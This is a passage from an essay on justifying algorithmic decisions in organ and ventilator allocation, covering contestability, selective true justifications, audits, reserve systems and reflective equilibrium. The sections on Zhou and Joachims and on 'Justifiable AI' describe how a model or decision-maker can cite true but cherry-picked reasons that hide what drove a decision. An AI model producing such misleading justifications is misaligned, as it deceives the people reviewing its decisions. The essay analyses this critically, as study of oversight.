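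According to *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026), experts have to justify a system with evidence that the model is reliable enough to use on a whole population, but a person contesting a single decision has to find the error themselves. That is a lot to ask of someone with liver failure, which is a good reason to provide help. Public officials and researchers interviewed for *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025) distinguished courts from less formal channels such as ombudspersons. The less formal channels would suit patients who can't wait for a trial.

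*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) ranks the grounds for challenging a decision by strength. The strongest is that the decision was wrong about the person. The second is that the facts on record did not support it. The third is that the model goes wrong for somebody similar, and the weakest is that it is inaccurate near this case. Computed explanations can establish only the two weakest grounds, but comparing several models can establish stronger ones. If five equally accurate models forecast that patient B would survive between three and seven years without a transplant, B would have a good case against a ranking that depended on a forecast of six years.

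But even the strongest of these challenges holds decision-makers only to their own principles, so it does not extend to the rule itself, and neither does the human review that EU law provides.

### A true reason for almost any decision

A service that only has to give good reasons might give reasons that had nothing to do with its decision. Zhou and Joachims (2023) measured how easy this would be in *How to Explain and Justify Almost Any Decision*, using forecasts of whether criminal defendants would be arrested again.

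They played the part of a dishonest decision-maker. Each justification could mention only two or three facts, such as a defendant's earlier convictions, and could never mention race, age or sex. It also had to be true, meaning that past defendants who shared those facts had reoffended at a significantly different rate from defendants overall. They searched the records of 4,937 people from one Florida county for such justifications, then tried to use them to defend four models' decisions about another 1,235 people.

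| Model | Decisions with a true, simple justification |
|---|---|
| Commercial score used by courts | 91% |
| Deliberately racist model, which sorted people by race | 88% |
| Perfect model, which knew who had reoffended | 92% |
| Random choice | 83% |

For 68% of the defendants, the records contained one justification for calling them high-risk and another for calling them low-risk. The method was to try many combinations of facts and report only one that supported the decision.

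Allocation may be even easier to defend in this way, as the three liver patients show. A hospital could say that A was closest to death, that B would live longest with the liver, or that C would gain the most years. Each statement is true and appeals to a principle that serious people defend, so a hospital that had taken a bribe could give a respectable justification for choosing any of the three.

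### Does it matter what drove the ranking?

The comparison with appeal courts looks weaker because courts do sometimes care what motivated a decision-maker. In *Tumey v. Ohio* (1927), the US Supreme Court overturned a conviction because the mayor who tried the case received a fee only if he convicted. The Court held that the defendant was entitled to an impartial judge however strong the evidence against him was. When a prosecutor seems to be excluding jurors because of their race, American judges ask for another plausible reason and must then decide whether it was the real one.

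One reply is to make the hospital choose its rule in advance, so that it could not cite need when A's family has paid and benefit when C's family has. This is nearly enough for a published formula such as the American liver score, because anyone with the data can recalculate the ranking. It is not enough when the forecasts come from a black box, because a forbidden factor could affect them without changing the published rule.

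Another way to check a stated reason is to compare many decisions. Muralidharan and Savulescu give the example of a bank that rejects a Black applicant with a credit score of 680 and says its cut-off is 720. That would be reasonable, except that the bank uses a cut-off of about 660 for similar white applicants. A rejection letter citing either cut-off would not look suspicious alone, but an auditor who saw letters to both groups would notice that the cut-offs differ.

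Zhou and Joachims tested this kind of audit and found it harder than it sounds. On average, 67% of the people to whom one of the commercial score's justifications could apply had received the same decision, compared with 62% for the racist model. Honest justifications also have exceptions if they are short enough to read, so an auditor would not know how many exceptions to allow.

Auditors did better when they ignored the official reasons and tested their own. When the researchers let justifications mention race, the racist model's figure rose from 62% to 92%, while the commercial score's rose only from 67% to 69%. This test requires only open records of cases and decisions, which transplant registries already hold, and no explanation from the decision-maker. But auditors can only test for factors that someone recorded.

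Muralidharan and Savulescu also question whether a hidden factor always makes a decision unfair. Suppose a bank's staff reject everyone with a score below 700. The software they consult secretly uses a cutoff of 710 for Indian applicants, but no Indian applicant scores between 700 and 710. They argue that the bank still treats everyone fairly, because its staff act on a consistent standard and would notice if the software broke it. The argument is plausible for a bank but doesn't apply to a national organ list, where nobody checks each patient's place against the stated standard before the computer makes an offer.

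People can sometimes conclude that a ranking is justified without knowing what drove it, if they can recalculate it or audit enough similar cases. Otherwise, they need to know what drove it to tell whether the stated reasons were the real ones. Zerilli (2022) notes that most research on explainability aims to help people assess whether a decision is justified. Babic and colleagues are right that an explanation does not justify anything by itself, but it can be evidence that a justification is honest.

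### What formal models take as given

All these checks compare a ranking with a rule, so somebody still has to defend the rule. Formal models can help by proving that a set of rules never contradicts itself, or by showing what would happen to different groups of patients under each of several rules. Models of triage guidelines, such as the Bremen study's, can at best do the same. But every such model starts from a chosen target, a list of relevant features and some way of trading one value against another, and it can't show that these choices are right.

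In *Hammer or Measuring Tape?*, Heinrichs (2023) describes two ways of using algorithms in healthcare. People can use an algorithm as a hammer, to carry out a theory of justice they have already settled on, or as a measuring tape, to find out how a principle affects different people. Heinrichs recommends measuring, and discusses an older American kidney policy as an example. The policy aimed to get the most healthy years of life from each kidney, so it gave weight to how well the donor's and patient's tissues matched. Most donors were white, and good matches are more common within an ethnic group, so fewer Black patients got kidneys although the policy never mentioned race.

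Giving less weight to tissue matching narrows the gap but loses some years of life. A computer can estimate both effects for any weight, but it can't determine how many years are worth losing to narrow the gap.

Heinrichs uses such cases to criticise accountability for reasonableness, the procedural standard described earlier. Fair-minded people may agree that every criterion is relevant without realising how the criteria together will affect some group, so they should measure the effects before they agree. Heinrichs also discusses the philosopher Alex Friedman's objection that even people who agree on which reasons are relevant may disagree about how much each should count, and that this can be just as hard to resolve as disagreement about relevance.

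Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel show how much there is to disagree about. They list eight principles, grouped under four aims:

- **Treating people equally:** a lottery, or first come, first served.
- **Favouring the worst off:** the sickest first, or the youngest first.
- **Doing the most good:** saving the most lives, or the most years of life.
- **Recognising social usefulness:** priority for people whose work others will need, or for people who have already made sacrifices, such as past organ donors.

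They argue that none of these is sufficient alone. The youngest-first principle, for instance, would put a baby ahead of a 20-year-old, even though the 20-year-old has made plans and received years of upbringing. Their own proposal, the complete lives system, combines several of the principles and gives the highest priority to adolescents and young adults. The system has no formula for weighing the principles against one another, so a programmer would have to supply one.

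The obvious formula is a weighted sum, like the American lung score. Suppose a score gives one point for each year of life a transplant would add and two points for each year a patient has waited. Patient F would gain 12 years and has just joined the list, so F has 12 points. Patient G would gain two years and has waited six, so G has 14 points and goes first. In general, if the weights are *w*₁ for years gained and *w*₂ for years waited, and F would gain *d* more years than G, G overtakes F by having waited more than

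*w*₁*d* / *w*₂

years longer. Here that is 1 × 10 / 2, or five years. However large F's advantage is, a long enough wait outweighs it.

The designers could cap the points for waiting, but then they would have to choose the cap. They could instead rank patients by years gained and use waiting time only to break ties. G's wait would then never outweigh F's gain, but a patient who stood to gain one extra day would rank above one who had waited a decade longer. The designers can use mathematics to work out exactly what each rule implies, but they would still have to decide whether a longer wait should ever make up for a smaller gain in survival.

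### Ten ventilators without a single score

In *Leaving No Ethical Value Behind* (2020), the economists Pathak and Sönmez and their colleagues proposed a reserve system for the pandemic that avoids putting every value on one scale. It divides the supply of a scarce treatment into categories, each with its own number of units and its own priority order. Schools and employers in several countries had long used similar systems.

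Suppose a hospital has ten ventilators for 20 patients, whom doctors have ranked by their chance of survival. The patient ranked first has an 87% chance with a ventilator, and the chance falls by three percentage points with each place. Patients 2, 5, 9, 12 and 15 are health workers. The hospital reserves three ventilators for health workers and leaves seven open to everyone, and it fills both categories in order of survival. (The figures are invented.)

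| Policy | Patients who get ventilators | Health workers among them | Expected survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reserve | 1 to 10 | 3 | 7.35 |
| Reserve filled first | 1 to 10 | 3 | 7.35 |
| Reserve filled last | 1 to 7, 9, 12 and 15 | 5 | 7.08 |

If the hospital fills the reserved category first, the reserve doesn't change who gets a ventilator. The three reserved ventilators go to patients 2, 5 and 9, who would have got one anyway, and the open ones go to the seven highest-ranked patients who remain. If the hospital fills the open category first, patients 2 and 5 get open ventilators, and the reserved ones go to patients 9, 12 and 15. Pathak and colleagues proved that, in general, filling a category later tends to help the people it is meant for. A hospital could therefore keep a published promise of "three of ten for health workers" and still give them no advantage.

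One advantage of a reserve over bonus points is that it lets the hospital recognise health workers' claim to priority while limiting how much it takes from other patients. If 12 of the 20 patients were health workers, a large enough bonus would give all ten ventilators to them. Pathak and colleagues note that fear of this result had led some American planners to drop priority for essential workers.

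It is also easy to explain. Patient 8, who has a 66% chance of survival, does not get a ventilator when the hospital fills the reserve last. Staff can say that every patient who got an open ventilator had at least a 69% chance of survival, and that the reserve was only for health workers. But patient 8 can still ask why patient 15, with a 45% chance, should get a ventilator instead.

Health workers' ability to save other people is a weak reason to reserve ventilators for them, since someone ill enough to need one will rarely be back at work before the wave is over. A better reason may be that they fell ill while taking risks for everyone else, although Patient 8 might reply that bus drivers took risks too. The hospital must decide who deserves a reserve, how large it should be, how to rank patients within it and when to fill it. In this example, the size and order together reduce the expected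 number of lives saved by 0.27, so the hospital has still set the exchange rate, but by choosing numbers of ventilators instead of points.

### Could a machine write the justification?

Muralidharan and Savulescu imagine a system they call Justifiable AI. A black box makes a recommendation, and a second model, trained on medicine and moral philosophy among other things, writes an argument for that recommendation. The argument does not have to describe how the black box reached it.

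In their example, a man called Dave has advanced cancer. His doctor favours chemotherapy, which might give him a few more years but would take away his enjoyment of food. The black box recommends palliative care, partly because of his ethnicity. Learning that ethnicity was a factor would not help the doctor, and might make her reject good advice. According to the second model, Dave comes from a community where shared meals are central, and he sees little point in living without them. The doctor had this information but overlooked it, and she can now ask Dave whether it is true.

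They admit that the second model would also write arguments for bad recommendations. They reply that an argument for a wrong decision must contain a false statement or a faulty step, which an expert might spot. The recidivism experiment suggests otherwise. Every justification in it was true and statistically supported, but misleading because it left out evidence. To notice the omission, an expert would have had to look for the opposite case as well.

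Babic, Savulescu and colleagues are more sceptical about automating justification. They argue that facts about patients can't determine which ethical principle to adopt, and that we have no "moral microscope" that would let a machine observe moral facts. They also think a machine couldn't settle the matter by learning what most people believe.

The two papers conflict less than they seem to. Dave's case depends on his own values, which he can confirm or deny. In the choice between A, B and C, the patients' interests conflict and the principles are in dispute, which is why METHAD leaves justice out. A language model trained on moral philosophy, including all the competing theories, could write a fluent argument for any of the three patients.

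It would be more useful to have the model argue for all three and let a committee compare the arguments, adopt one as its own and answer for it. *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* defines accountability as an obligation to justify one's conduct to someone, with a possible sanction if that person finds the justification inadequate. A committee can lose its authority or be forced to change its rule, but nobody can hold a language model to account in this way.

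### Testing principles against cases

The committee needs a method for choosing between the arguments. Many philosophers recommend reflective equilibrium, which Rawls made famous. People start with their judgements about particular cases and the principles that seem to explain them. Where the two conflict, they revise whichever has less support, and continue until their judgements, principles and wider moral theories fit together.

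Suppose a liver committee starts with the principle that each liver should go to whoever would gain the most years of life. A member then describes two equally ill patients. One would gain 20 years, and the other would gain only 15 because of an unrelated disability that shortens life. The principle always favours the patient without the disability, and most of the committee think this is unjust. They could decide that their reaction is mistaken, or amend the principle to count no more than ten years for anyone, in which case the two patients would tie.

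Members must test the amended principle against new cases too. It also treats a 30-year-old who would gain 40 years as equal to a 70-year-old who would gain ten. Members who think the young have a stronger claim must amend it again, perhaps by giving priority to people who have lived fewer years, and then check whether the new version still treats the patient with the disability fairly.

The British liver score's five-year cap is a ceiling of this kind. Its designers' motivating reason was a lack of data. Protecting patients with shorter life expectancies might be a normative reason for some ceiling, though not obviously for one as low as five years. To defend the cap on this ground, NHSBT would have to show that the cap helps these patients enough to justify the disadvantage to younger ones.

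Savulescu has argued for a collective version of the method that starts from surveys of public preferences and tests them against moral theories. Software could help by searching for pairs of patients for whom the committee's principles conflict, much as GenEth prompts ethicists for contrasting cases.

The usual objection is that people can reach a coherent position and still be wrong. A committee of prejudiced people could make their principles fit their prejudices, and two sensible committees could settle on different rules. Including people with different starting points makes the first problem less likely, but it may make agreement harder. If the committee can't agree on a rule, it can still reject any that nobody can defend, such as a penalty for red sports cars. It can also reopen the question when someone like Tom describes a case its members hadn't considered.
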